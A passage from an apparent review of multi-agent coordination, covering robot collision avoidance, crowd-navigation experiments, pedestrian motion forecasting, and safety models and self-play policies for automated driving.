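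A robot can't measure how much time the others lose, so Kaminka and Douchan had it multiply the number of robots nearby by a guess based on its own records. One such guess is the average avoidance time of the robot's quickest method, 2 seconds in the example. With three robots nearby, this adds 6 seconds to the robot's own avoidance time. The estimated index is then (2 + 6)/10 = 0.80 for pushing and (5 + 6)/20 = 0.55 for backing off, so the robot backs off.

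The robot makes the right choice here only because pushing leads to another collision sooner. If the next collision came after 20 seconds in both cases, the estimates would be 0.40 for pushing and 0.55 for backing off, and the robot would push however much time the others lost. This version of the estimate discourages frequent collisions but can't distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one. The theory also assumes that every robot takes part in every collision, which is unrealistic for a large group.

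In a warehouse simulator, 20 robots chose between dodging for 20 milliseconds and dodging for 2,000. When the researchers fixed the proportions, groups did best when about 30 to 50 percent of choices were the short dodge, and worst when all the robots made the same choice. Robots that learned from their own losses also developed different habits from one another and did well. The original index outperformed all the estimates of the aligned one with a standard learning rule, but the estimate based on the quickest method did best with a rule designed for continuous time.

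Kaminka and Douchan also tested small real robots on a 150 by 80 centimetre table. With four robots, the best arrangement was for all of them to use the short dodge. With eight, a mixture was better, and robots that learned from the original index found one in which about half the choices were short dodges. How much harm a selfish index can do therefore depends on the setting, and an imperfectly corrected index may do no better.

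### Learning where other robots matter

Foraging robots in these experiments respond to whichever robot is close. A learning robot could instead track where all the others are, but the number of situations it must learn about grows quickly with the number of robots. In a building with 100 squares, two robots can be in 10,000 combinations of positions and three robots in a million. Most of these combinations don't matter for coordination. De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé point out in *Adaptive State Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that automated vehicles may need to coordinate at the entrance of a corridor but can plan independently while they are far apart.

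The robots can learn for themselves where these places are. In *Learning of coordination* (2009), Melo and Veloso gave each agent an extra action for looking at the other agent before choosing a move. Looking carries a penalty, so the agent learns to do it only where the information prevents a larger loss, and to act everywhere else as if it were alone.

De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé (2010) used a statistical test instead of an extra action. In their method, CQ-learning (Coordinating Q-learning), an agent starts with the rewards it receives in each situation when alone, then compares them with those it receives when others are present. Where the test finds a difference, the agent adds information about the others to its description of the situation. *Transfer Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, which builds on CQ-learning, contrasts both methods with approaches in which agents always observe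 each other.

For example, two robots work in a building divided into 50 squares, with a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. A robot loses 1 point for each step and another 10 for each collision.

1. The first robot learns its route alone. Entering the corridor from the west costs it about 1 point each time.
2. The second robot starts work. In its next 20 entries from the west, the first robot collides four times, so the average cost rises to 3 points. The test finds that this is more than chance would explain.
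3. The robot checks where the other was on each occasion. All four collisions happened when the other was at the east entrance.
4. It adds one new situation, "I am at the west entrance and the other is at the east entrance", and learns separately what to do there. Waiting costs 1 point and entering can cost 11, so it learns to wait.

The robot now has 51 situations to learn instead of 2,500. Its habit of waiting at the west entrance reflects what the other robot usually does next, so the habit amounts to an implicit model of that robot, covering a single situation. If the second robot also learns to wait, both stand still and lose a point per step until one tries entering, much like the drivers at the junction without signals.

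De Hauwere and colleagues also had agents look for common features in the conflicts they had found. An agent can then apply what it learned at one corridor to another that it has never entered. The loss from a bad move may also appear only later. If the corridor is long, both robots can enter without trouble and meet in the middle. The test detects the loss there, but by then neither robot has a good move left. *Solving Delayed Coordination Problems in MAS* (De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé, 2011) presents a method that detects the need for coordination several steps before the loss occurs.

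All these agents take account of others because others reduce their own reward. Suppose a robot stops at the corridor entrance to sort its parcels while another waits behind it. The first robot gets the same reward as it would alone, so CQ-learning finds no conflict, and an extra action for looking around wouldn't help it. Only the waiting robot loses reward and can learn from the loss, but it can't make the first one move. The first robot would learn to sort its parcels elsewhere only if its objective included the other's delay.

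The agents also have to suffer a loss before they can learn to avoid it. The robot in the corridor had to collide four times to discover one dangerous situation. As with back-off, this is acceptable only where collisions do little harm.

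## Robots that move through crowds

A robot crossing a hospital lobby must avoid hitting people from the start, so it can't rely on learning from collisions as a foraging robot can. Fixed lanes and priorities don't help much there, because people walk where they like. Most robots built for crowds therefore forecast where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds. Researchers disagree about how accurate these forecasts need to be and whether they must include people's reactions to the robot.

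### Splitting the correction

ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) lets robots avoid each other without communicating. Van den Berg, Guy and colleagues described it in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011). Each robot observes its neighbours' positions, velocities and sizes, but not their destinations.

Whether robots A and B collide depends on their relative velocity, which is A's velocity minus B's. The relative velocities that lead to a collision within a chosen time, *τ*, form a set called the velocity obstacle. If the current relative velocity lies in this set, each robot works out *u*, the smallest change that would take it to the edge. Each robot then makes half of that change. If A's current velocity is *a*, A may choose any velocity *v* for which

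(*v* − (*a* + *u*/2)) · *n* ≥ 0.

Here *n* is an arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the set at the edge point that *u* leads to. The dot means multiplying the matching components of two arrows and adding the results. The velocities that meet the condition form a half-plane, the region on one side of a straight line in the plane of possible velocities. For B, *u* and *n* point the opposite way.

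Suppose two robots, A and B, each 1 metre wide, drive straight at each other at 1 metre per second. Their centres are 10 metres apart and *τ* is 10 seconds. Velocities are written as components in A's forward direction and to A's left, so A's velocity is (1, 0), B's is (−1, 0), and A's velocity relative to B is (2, 0). The centres must stay at least 1 metre apart. If A passes on its right, the smallest change to the relative velocity that ensures this is about (−0.02, −0.2), which is almost entirely sideways. A makes half of this change and moves at (0.99, −0.1), while B changes its velocity by the same amount in the opposite direction and moves at (−0.99, 0.1). They draw level after about five seconds, when each has moved half a metre to its own right, so they just pass. A's original velocity breaks the condition, because it makes the left side of the formula about −0.1.

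Passing on the left would take an equally small change, so the robots also need a convention about which side to pass on, as they do in the corridor.

ORCA guarantees that two robots will not collide within time *τ* if each chooses a velocity from its allowed half-plane. A robot with several neighbours has one half-plane for each, and picks the velocity closest to its preferred one that lies in all of them. In a dense crowd there may be no such velocity. The robot then picks the one that falls least outside the half-planes, and is no longer guaranteed to avoid collisions.

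The guarantee also requires the other agent to follow the same rule. If B is a person who walks straight on, A's half of the change would leave their centres only half a metre apart when they meet. A recalculates many times a second and can make up the difference, but only if it has enough time and room. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tried an earlier version of the method in a university cafeteria. Errors in tracking people made the robot behave erratically, and it sometimes failed to respond to a person walking directly at it. They also objected that people don't choose velocities in the set way the method assumes.

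Researchers often use ORCA to simulate pedestrians, which can make a robot look better than it is. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) cites an earlier finding that an agent that never avoided anyone was safer in a simulated ORCA crowd than agents that followed ORCA. The simulated pedestrians yielded so readily that they did all the avoiding.

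### Why robots freeze

A robot can also fail by being too careful. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot" problem, in which a planner rates every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Such a robot forecasts each person's path separately and looks for a route that avoids everywhere someone might be. The areas to avoid grow as the forecast reaches further ahead, and in a dense crowd they soon cover the whole floor.

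Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that a robot can freeze even if its planner knows exactly where each person is going to walk, so more accurate forecasts are not enough. The example is a row of people approaching shoulder to shoulder. Suppose the gaps between them are 30 centimetres wide and the robot is 60 centimetres wide. If the robot treats their paths as fixed, it finds no way through. But two neighbours only have to move 15 centimetres each to let it pass, and people often make room. The robot needs to predict how their paths will change if it moves towards them.

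Trautman and Krause's remedy is a joint forecast of the robot and the people around it, which they call interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process assigns a probability to every possible path, favouring paths that fit a person's movements so far. The method starts with one for each person and one for the robot. It then multiplies the probabilities of their paths, and lowers the result whenever two of the paths come too close. For each pair and each moment, it multiplies by

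1 − *α* × *e*^(−*d*/(2*h*²)),

where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. If *α* is 1 and *h* is half a metre, the factor is 0 for two agents in the same place, 0.63 at half a metre and 0.98 at two metres.

In the example with the row of people, a combination of paths in which everyone stays on course and the robot goes straight ahead has a very low probability, while one in which two people move aside slightly has a higher probability. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the next step on its own path, and repeats the calculation with new observations. It therefore plans by predicting what a cooperative member of the crowd would do in its place.

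### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

Trautman and colleagues tested the method in 488 runs over about three months in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to travel six metres through ordinary lunchtime crowds, which reached a density of nearly one person per square metre. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the researchers counted these runs as unsafe.

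Two of the three planners tested used versions of the joint forecast, one of which also estimated where people were heading, such as the pizza counter. The third, a noncooperative planner, used the same destination estimates but ignored people's reactions to the robot. It happened to face denser crowds, so the last column of the table reweights the results to give all three planners its mix of crowd densities.

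| Forecast | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs at equal densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations but no reactions | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Reactions but no destinations | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Reactions and destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The reweighted figures are rough, because the joint planners made few runs in the densest crowds. The joint forecasts still do better in these figures, although by a smaller margin, and predicting how people will react seems more useful than knowing where they are going. The noncooperative planner often tried to creep along the walls to avoid the crowd, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do this safely.

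A simpler planner drove straight towards the goal and slowed down or stopped for people. It was always safe without predicting people's reactions, but it made no progress in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators steering the robot by remote control did better than all the automatic planners and never needed an emergency stop.

People had to notice the robot before they would make room for it. In crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, customers could hardly see an early version with a camera and a laptop on top. The researchers made it bulkier and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face, and customers responded well. The operator, who had to stay within a few metres, probably influenced the crowd too.

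### Forecasting that people will keep walking

The simplest forecast of a pedestrian's path assumes constant velocity, repeating the person's most recent step. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared this forecast with neural networks on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places. Each method used 3.2 seconds of a person's movement to predict the next 4.8.

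The constant-velocity forecast was off by 0.39 metres on average, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 for two leading neural networks. Some other networks produce 20 possible paths, and researchers score only the most accurate one. When Schöller and colleagues added random variation in direction to the constant-velocity forecast and scored it the same way, its error was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 for Social GAN, the leading network of this type. This scoring understates the error a robot would face with any of these methods, because the robot can't tell in advance which of the 20 paths is right.

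The networks did badly partly because they had learned how people walked in particular places. Most people in the training scenes walked along one direction, but most people in a scene outside a hotel walked at right angles to it. Measuring movements relative to the person and rotating the training paths at random reduced one simple network's error in the hotel scene from 1.59 metres to 0.30 metres. Networks given only a person's latest step were as accurate as those given all 3.2 seconds of movement.

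Information about neighbours didn't help either. Even when Schöller and colleagues gave the networks the true future positions of the 12 closest people, the networks' average errors were no smaller than without any information about neighbours. The researchers concluded that interactions either are too hard to predict or have little effect on most paths. The second explanation fits with the importance of reactions in the cafeteria, because an average over thousands of ordinary steps barely reflects the few moments when two people have to make room for each other.

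The constant-velocity forecast leaves out cooperation. According to *Winding Through* (2021), this can cause freezing and the "reciprocal dance", in which two walkers keep stepping to the same side.

### Testing forecasts in the same planner

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it improves what the robot does. To test whether it does, researchers put different forecasts into the same planner. The planner is usually model predictive control, which compares many possible movements over the next few seconds and scores each for progress and distance from people. The robot carries out the first part of the best movement, then plans again.

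Poddar and colleagues compared two ways of predicting people's paths, constant velocity and Social GAN, on a self-balancing robot in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. In some trials, three people crossed the space normally. In others, one person walked straight ahead without trying to avoid the robot, or suddenly turned back. With 20 sampled paths, Social GAN had smaller errors in all three situations. When people walked normally, its error was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.39 for constant velocity. But the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the methods in how close the robot came to people or how long it took to reach its goal.

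The experiment had only 10 or 20 trials per method in each situation, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The difference in accuracy is also less clear, because when Social GAN produced a single path, it was more accurate than constant velocity only when people walked normally. Poddar and colleagues gave two further explanations. Even the better forecast was often wrong by almost a metre, which is a lot in such a small space. Social GAN also predicted the robot's own path together with everyone else's, so its forecasts of the people became less reliable whenever the planner chose a different path for the robot.

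In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025) ran a delivery robot through ten scenes twice, once predicting trajectories with constant velocity and once with a small neural network. They found a difference between the two.

| Pedestrians | Closest distance, constant velocity | Closest distance, network | Time, constant velocity | Time, network |
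|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 m | 0.50 m | 18.8 s | 14.8 s |
| 2 | 0.22 m | 0.30 m | 19.8 s | 24.8 s |
| 3 | 0.19 m | 0.26 m | 18.7 s | 21.2 s |

The network kept the robot further from people but also made it slower when there were two or three pedestrians. Each figure is an average of only three or four runs, so the pattern may not be reliable.

In *LiDAR-based Crowd Navigation with Visible Edge Group Representation*, Wang and Steinfeld (2026) tested a planner that treats people who walk together as one obstacle. They ran it in simulations based on the same pedestrian recordings that Schöller and colleagues used. When the simulated people reacted to the robot, its average closest distance to anyone was 1.67 metres without a forecast, 1.81 metres with a constant-velocity forecast, and 1.80 and 1.82 metres with two learned forecasts. The robot therefore stayed somewhat farther from people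 when it had a forecast, but the type of forecast made little difference.

### Forecasts that respond to the robot's plan

These comparisons mostly change how well the planner predicts people's paths, not whether it expects them to react. *SICNav-Diffusion* (Samavi, Lem and colleagues, 2025) changes both. Its neural network forecasts everyone's paths together, so the predicted people are less likely to walk into each other. When the planner considers a movement for the robot, it uses ORCA to adjust the forecast so that the people also avoid the robot.

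They first tested the system in 500 simulated meetings between a robot and three people in a corridor 1.75 metres wide. The table compares it with two planners that used constant velocity.

| Forecast | Predicted people react to the plan | Robot reached its goal | Average time | Collisions per second | Stops per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint neural network | Yes | 100% | 6.8 s | 0.006 | 0.20 |
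| Constant velocity | Yes | 95% | 8.9 s | 0.005 | 0.73 |
| Constant velocity | No | 97% | 6.5 s | 0.018 | 0.55 |

Including people's reactions reduced collisions by about two thirds. It also made the robot slower and more likely to stop with the constant-velocity forecast, but with the neural network the robot was almost as fast as when it ignored reactions. The simulation favours this design because the simulated people followed ORCA, the same rule the planner used to predict their reactions.

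In 240 laboratory runs with real people, the forecasts performed about equally well when one person was present. With two or three people, the joint network gave the shortest times and the most direct routes. When the robot assumed that people would keep a constant velocity, it sometimes treated a brief sidestep as a lasting change of direction. It then turned into the space the person was about to return to, forcing them further off course. A better forecast therefore helped in this planner, but the joint network didn't consistently predict positions more accurately than the other networks, so average error doesn't explain its advantage.

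### When people do not make room

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, ran a larger test with 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of participants built towers of blocks at six small tables in a 3.5-metre square while a robot drove between them. The robot used the same planner in all five trials but a different forecast of people's movements in each. One version ignored people completely. The table gives the average errors of the other four.

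| Forecast | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stand still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Neural network (HST) | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| Cooperative planner (CoHAN) | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Predictions that assumed constant velocity were the most accurate at both sites, ahead of those from the network trained on recordings of crowds. Lower error was associated with slightly lower productivity for the participants and for the team as a whole.

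Stratton and colleagues explain that forecasts with the same average error can have different consequences. If a forecast underestimates a person's speed, for example, the robot may try to pass in front of the person and block their way. An equally large error in another direction might do no harm.

The robot that ignored people reached more tables per second than any other version, and its teams were more productive than teams using the neural network or the cooperative planner. Some participants found it more predictable. But it caused more discomfort than the neural network, and it was safe only because people avoided it and its top speed was 0.3 metres per second. The stubborn agent in a simulated ORCA crowd likewise left all the avoiding to others.

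Both ORCA and the joint forecast from the cafeteria rely on people to help avoid collisions. Stratton and colleagues measured this help with a score that is positive when a person's or robot's movement helps prevent a collision and negative when it makes one more likely. In Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.18 and the participants 0.02. In Michigan, the robot averaged 0.03 and the participants −0.04, so on average the participants there made collisions slightly more likely. They often reached around the robot to place their blocks.

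The cooperative planner assumes that people and the robot do equal shares of the avoiding. Its forecasts were much worse in Michigan than in Toulouse, because people in Michigan cooperated less. The Michigan robot was slim and weighed 25 kilograms, while the Toulouse robot weighed 227. The researchers suspect that people found the small robot easier to ignore, but they can't rule out other differences between the sites. Trautman and colleagues had a similar problem before they put a hat on their robot.

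A joint forecast therefore helps only if it correctly predicts how much people will give way. The robot may freeze if the forecast is too low, or drive into someone's path if it is too high. The results also show that there can be a tradeoff between the robot's efficiency and people's, since people walked faster when the robot took less direct routes.

### Walkers looking at their phones

People must also be able to predict the robot. Wang and Steinfeld tested their planner on a real robot with six participants and compared it with a learned policy that often passed close to people. When the robot travelled along with one group and met two others, it made a wide detour around the oncoming people. Participants rated this less comfortable and less natural than the learned policy's behaviour, although the robot kept further away. Some said its movements were hard to predict.

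An experiment without robots shows what can happen when this kind of prediction fails. Pedestrians on busy two-way streets form one-way lanes without a designer or leader. *Robust spatial self-organization in crowds of asynchronous pedestrians* explains that these lanes make traffic more efficient. In *Mutual anticipation can contribute to self-organization in human crowds*, Murakami, Feliciani and colleagues (2021) had two groups of 27 people walk towards each other along a straight path. In some trials, three members of one group did simple arithmetic on their phones as they walked.

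Lanes took longer to form when the phone users were at the front of their group, where they met the oncoming walkers first. Both the phone users and the people not using phones had difficulty avoiding collisions. The attentive walkers did not fully compensate for three distracted people, which suggests that it is not enough for only one of two walkers to anticipate the other. Murakami and colleagues concluded that avoiding a collision is normally a cooperative process in which each walker anticipates the other. ORCA has a similar weakness, because a robot that makes half of the correction needs its neighbour to make the other half.

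The phones may have affected more than anticipation, because a person looking at a screen sees less of the oncoming crowd and may walk less steadily, which makes that person harder to predict. A follow-up, *Spontaneous behavioral coordination between avoiding pedestrians requires mutual anticipation*, studied pairs of pedestrians avoiding each other. Two attentive people adjusted their speed and direction to each other until they had passed. Visually distracting one of them weakened this coordination, but hiding only the walkers' gaze from each other did not change how they walked. Visual distraction limits both what a walker sees and what that walker can predict, so the experiments can't fully separate the two effects.

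## Cars on public roads

Misjudging each other is more dangerous for drivers than for pedestrians because a collision between cars can kill someone. The traffic code settles most encounters between drivers in advance, but not all. For example, when a car is joining a busy motorway from a slip road, there may be no gap long enough unless another driver slows down. Engineers disagree about how much information the car needs about the drivers who might slow down.

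### Leaving room for the worst reasonable case

One approach is for a car to leave enough room for anything that others might reasonably do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns this approach into a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The formulas are based on the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to take reasonable precautions but not to guard against everything. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from swerving into it, and a car that refused ever to be surrounded couldn't drive on public roads.

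For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the follower's speed and *w* is the leader's. In the worst case, the leader suddenly brakes at the highest rate the model allows, *B*. The follower takes a response time *ρ* to react, during which it may still be accelerating at rate *a*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes, and the third gives the distance it then needs to stop. The last term subtracts the leader's stopping distance.

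Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the response time is 1 second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The table shows how this distance depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Follower responds in 0.5 seconds | 40.4 m |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 26.3 m |
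| Leader may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Leader may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

The follower has to measure the gap and both cars' speeds, but it doesn't have to work out what the driver in front intends. It assumes that the leader won't brake harder than a set limit, which is the same for every driver. If the leader does brake harder, the guarantee against a collision no longer holds. The follower can't observe how hard another car is able to brake, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed that regulators set the limit. A higher limit covers more emergencies but requires longer gaps, and assuming that every leader could stop instantly would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

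When the gap becomes too short, the follower must brake until it is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that does this never hits the one in front if the leader stays within the limit and doesn't reverse. They extended the proof to several lanes and to junctions, where all cars must respond properly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a machine-checked proof for cars following each other in a lane. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is therefore a social law, like the traffic laws for robots on a grid, but it restricts how cars respond to danger and lets them choose their routes.

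The formulas also determine who is to blame for a crash. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and blame depends on which gap became too short last. If the cars were already in the same lane when the lengthwise gap became too short, the rear car should have braked. If they were already too close lengthwise and then drifted together, the car moving sideways should have stopped drifting. A driver who cuts in 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 72 kilometres per hour is therefore to blame if that car can't stop in time, even though it hits from behind. At junctions, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other's path. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also say that "right of way is given, not taken", so a car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction, if it has room to.

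The model uses predictions when a car breaks the rules. If another car fails to respond properly, the model requires a car to take evasive action where it can do so without causing another accident. To plan this, the car assumes that the offender will keep accelerating or braking at its current rate. In Southey's scheme for stuck robots, each robot likewise predicts the others' movements only after the law has failed.

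### Counting on the other driver's reaction

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lets a car merge from a slip road in front of another if it leaves that car enough room to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected a stricter rule that would forbid making anyone else slow down, because cars that obeyed it would block traffic. Their model does not determine which permitted manoeuvre is best or whether the other driver will make room.

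In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues proposed a planning method that relies on the other driver's reaction. The car predicts how the other driver would respond to each manoeuvre it considers, then chooses the one with the best outcome for itself. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) distinguishes this approach, in which the car and the person have separate objectives and influence each other's actions, from planning in which they share a single objective, as in the joint forecasts that kept robots from freezing in crowds. For example, a car on a slip road may merge because it predicts that the other driver will brake, whereas it would have predicted a collision if it had assumed constant speeds.

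Predicting how other drivers will react can also make a car interfere with them more. According to *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, cars were starting to become more aggressive as planners adopted this game-theoretic approach. If a car predicts that others will brake to avoid a crash, it can save time by cutting in front of them. People aren't perfectly rational, so a driver may brake later than the car predicts, or not at all.

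Some planners interfere with drivers to learn about them. In the simulations in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), an automated car tries to find out how fast the driver behind it wants to go. If it only watched, it would conclude that the driver wants to go no faster than it does, because the driver is stuck behind it, so it probes for a reaction. If the driver seems to want a higher speed, the car slows down next to a gap in the neighbouring lane, and the driver soon moves over. The car can do this because it has a model of the driver, but it blocks the driver in the process.

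### Estimating how selfish a driver is

Drivers differ in how willing they are to make room. Schwarting and colleagues (2019) represented this willingness with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to others' welfare. It is an angle, *φ*, and *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives the usual formula:

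total utility = cos *φ* × own utility + sin *φ* × the other's utility.

At 0° a driver cares only about itself, at 45° it cares equally about both, and at 90° it cares only about the other.

Suppose a driver on the motorway gets a utility of 1 from keeping its speed and 0.7 from slowing down to let another car in. The other car gets 0 if it waits and 1 if it merges. A driver at 0° keeps its speed. At 45°, keeping its speed is worth 0.71 and slowing down is worth 1.20, so the driver slows down. Drivers start slowing down at about 17°. A merging car that has seen a driver make room for others can infer that the driver's angle is probably above 17°. It doesn't need the exact angle, because every driver above 17° will let it in. As in the work of Lauffer and colleagues, only differences that change the best response matter.

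*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) reports that Schwarting and colleagues' game-theoretic model explained and reproduced human driving better when it included social preferences. This is evidence that drivers differ in ways that a car can use. The formula requires dividing the benefits of each manoeuvre between the two drivers, but avoiding a crash benefits both. The planner also has to search for a Nash equilibrium between the drivers, a computation that *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* describes as long and complex.

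### A simple rule that won a competition

Much of driving doesn't require such a detailed model. The Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber and colleagues published in 2000, is a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner built on this formula. The planner won the 2023 competition on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recordings of real traffic. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), the winning version added a learned component, but that component corrected only the later points of the planned path and had little influence on the driving.

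The planner never changes lanes, a manoeuvre in which other drivers' reactions matter a great deal. When Dauner and colleagues had it try, it often collided while between two lanes. The other cars in nuPlan also follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, so the benchmark contains little human behaviour to predict beyond what was in the recordings at the start. The result shows that a simple rule is enough for much ordinary driving, but it provides little evidence about whether one is enough for merging among impatient drivers.

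### Learning to drive among copies

Designers can also leave out both the worst-case formulas and the separate predictor, and let a network learn from experience. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy entirely in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any recordings of human drivers. Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 cars, and the same neural network drove every moving car, cyclist and pedestrian. The network drove 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

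Each agent received rewards for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements. The researchers varied the weights at random, so some agents drove cautiously and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. An agent could see the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby agents, but not their destinations or reward weights.

In one test, cars had to merge where an obstruction reduced several motorway lanes to one. Early in training, they drove out of their lanes and crashed. Later they avoided collisions, but those in the far lane often failed to get through. After about 90 million kilometres, all of them reliably got through.

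The finished policy outperformed the best earlier systems on three benchmarks, although each of those systems was designed or trained for a particular one. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers judged that none were its fault. In Waymax, a simulator based on recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged that it could have avoided five. In most of the others, a simulated car drove into it or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

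In a separate test, copies of the policy drove among each other with their rewards set to prioritise safety. They averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, but under very different conditions. Every simulated driver was a cautious copy, and the researchers had reduced the random errors in the cars' movements.

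The Waymax results show how much it matters who else is on the road. The scenarios last roughly 8 to 14 seconds each, so the five avoidable collisions occurred in about 100 to 170 hours of driving, or one every 20 to 34 hours. When the policy drove among copies of itself, there was one incident of any kind in 17.5 years. The comparison is rough because the Waymax scenarios include difficult merges and turns, and faulty observations contributed to some of the collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had warned in 2017 about relying on distance driven in simulation. Even if a simulator predicts one policy's accidents correctly, another policy may confuse human drivers by doing something odd, and the simulator may not reproduce that confusion.

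### Whether the network has a model of other drivers

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues showed that a driving policy can perform well in simulation without a separate component for predicting other cars, though the policy may still model them internally. It changed lanes when a scripted car cut into its lane, and it passed a car that stopped unexpectedly ahead. The policy may have been anticipating where the other cars were going, but it could also have learned to react only to their current positions and speeds.

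A second network, which estimated future rewards during training, provides clearer evidence. It rated standing still in front of a moving car as dangerous. When the researchers raised the speed of the car it was rating, the danger zone shifted to behind the other car. These estimates contain information about where the other car will be. However, this network only helped to train the policy and does not drive the car.

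Most plausibly, training left a limited, implicit model of other drivers in the policy. The policy has no memory, so it can't infer from a driver's behavior ten seconds ago that the driver is selfish, as Schwarting and colleagues' method can. It can only learn what drivers in a given position and at a given speed usually do next.

A driving policy does not necessarily need to train with copies of itself to learn to drive among other cars. *DriveZero* (2026) compares self-play with training a single car among simulated traffic. The two methods performed similarly on average across six evaluations, although the self-play versions had trained for twice as many updates. Both methods gave the policy experience of other cars, so the comparison does not show whether a policy needs that experience.

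Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave their policy the positions of nearby cars directly, whereas a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving behaviour learned through self-play carried over to real-world observations after light adaptation of the perception system.

### Conventions that human drivers don't share

Copies that train together can develop habits that nobody else follows, like the robots from different workshops in the corridor. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar but much smaller networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and found such habits. They hope to use the networks in a real car there.

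In each of 63 test encounters, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road while another approached from a side road with a give-way line, and they would have collided if both had kept their speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of cases. Hiding the line from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter. The copies driving the cars had a reliable way to decide who went first, but it wasn't the rule in the traffic code.

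This works as long as both drivers are copies. If a copy on the side road expects the main-road car to give way, and a human driving that car expects to go first, both may go. If the copy is on the main road and stops for a human who is already waiting, neither moves, as at the junction without signals. The researchers did not reward cars for giving way at these lines, partly because they couldn't find a general way to tell whether a car had done so.

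Sisask and colleagues saw the policy get stuck for a similar reason on the CARLA benchmark, where the other cars follow programmed rules. It sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was coming towards it. Both braked in time, but then neither cleared the way. The researchers concluded that the policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. The network they studied most closely scored 29 out of 100 on the main CARLA test, compared with 93 for Gigaflow, but much of the difference came from missed turns, red lights and stop signs. It avoided collisions with other vehicles about as well as Gigaflow did.

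In the training data, careless drivers, those with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range, were involved in 49 percent of collisions, although only about 19 percent of pairs would include such a driver if pairs formed at random. The other driver's penalty made little difference, so a careful driver can compensate only partly for a careless one, as with the distracted pedestrians.

Researchers can make self-play produce more human-like driving by adding human data. *SPACeR* (2025) describes a method that rewards a policy for behaving as a separate model of human driving would predict. The cars can still learn from each other, but their training again includes a model of people.

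### Robotaxis in each other's way

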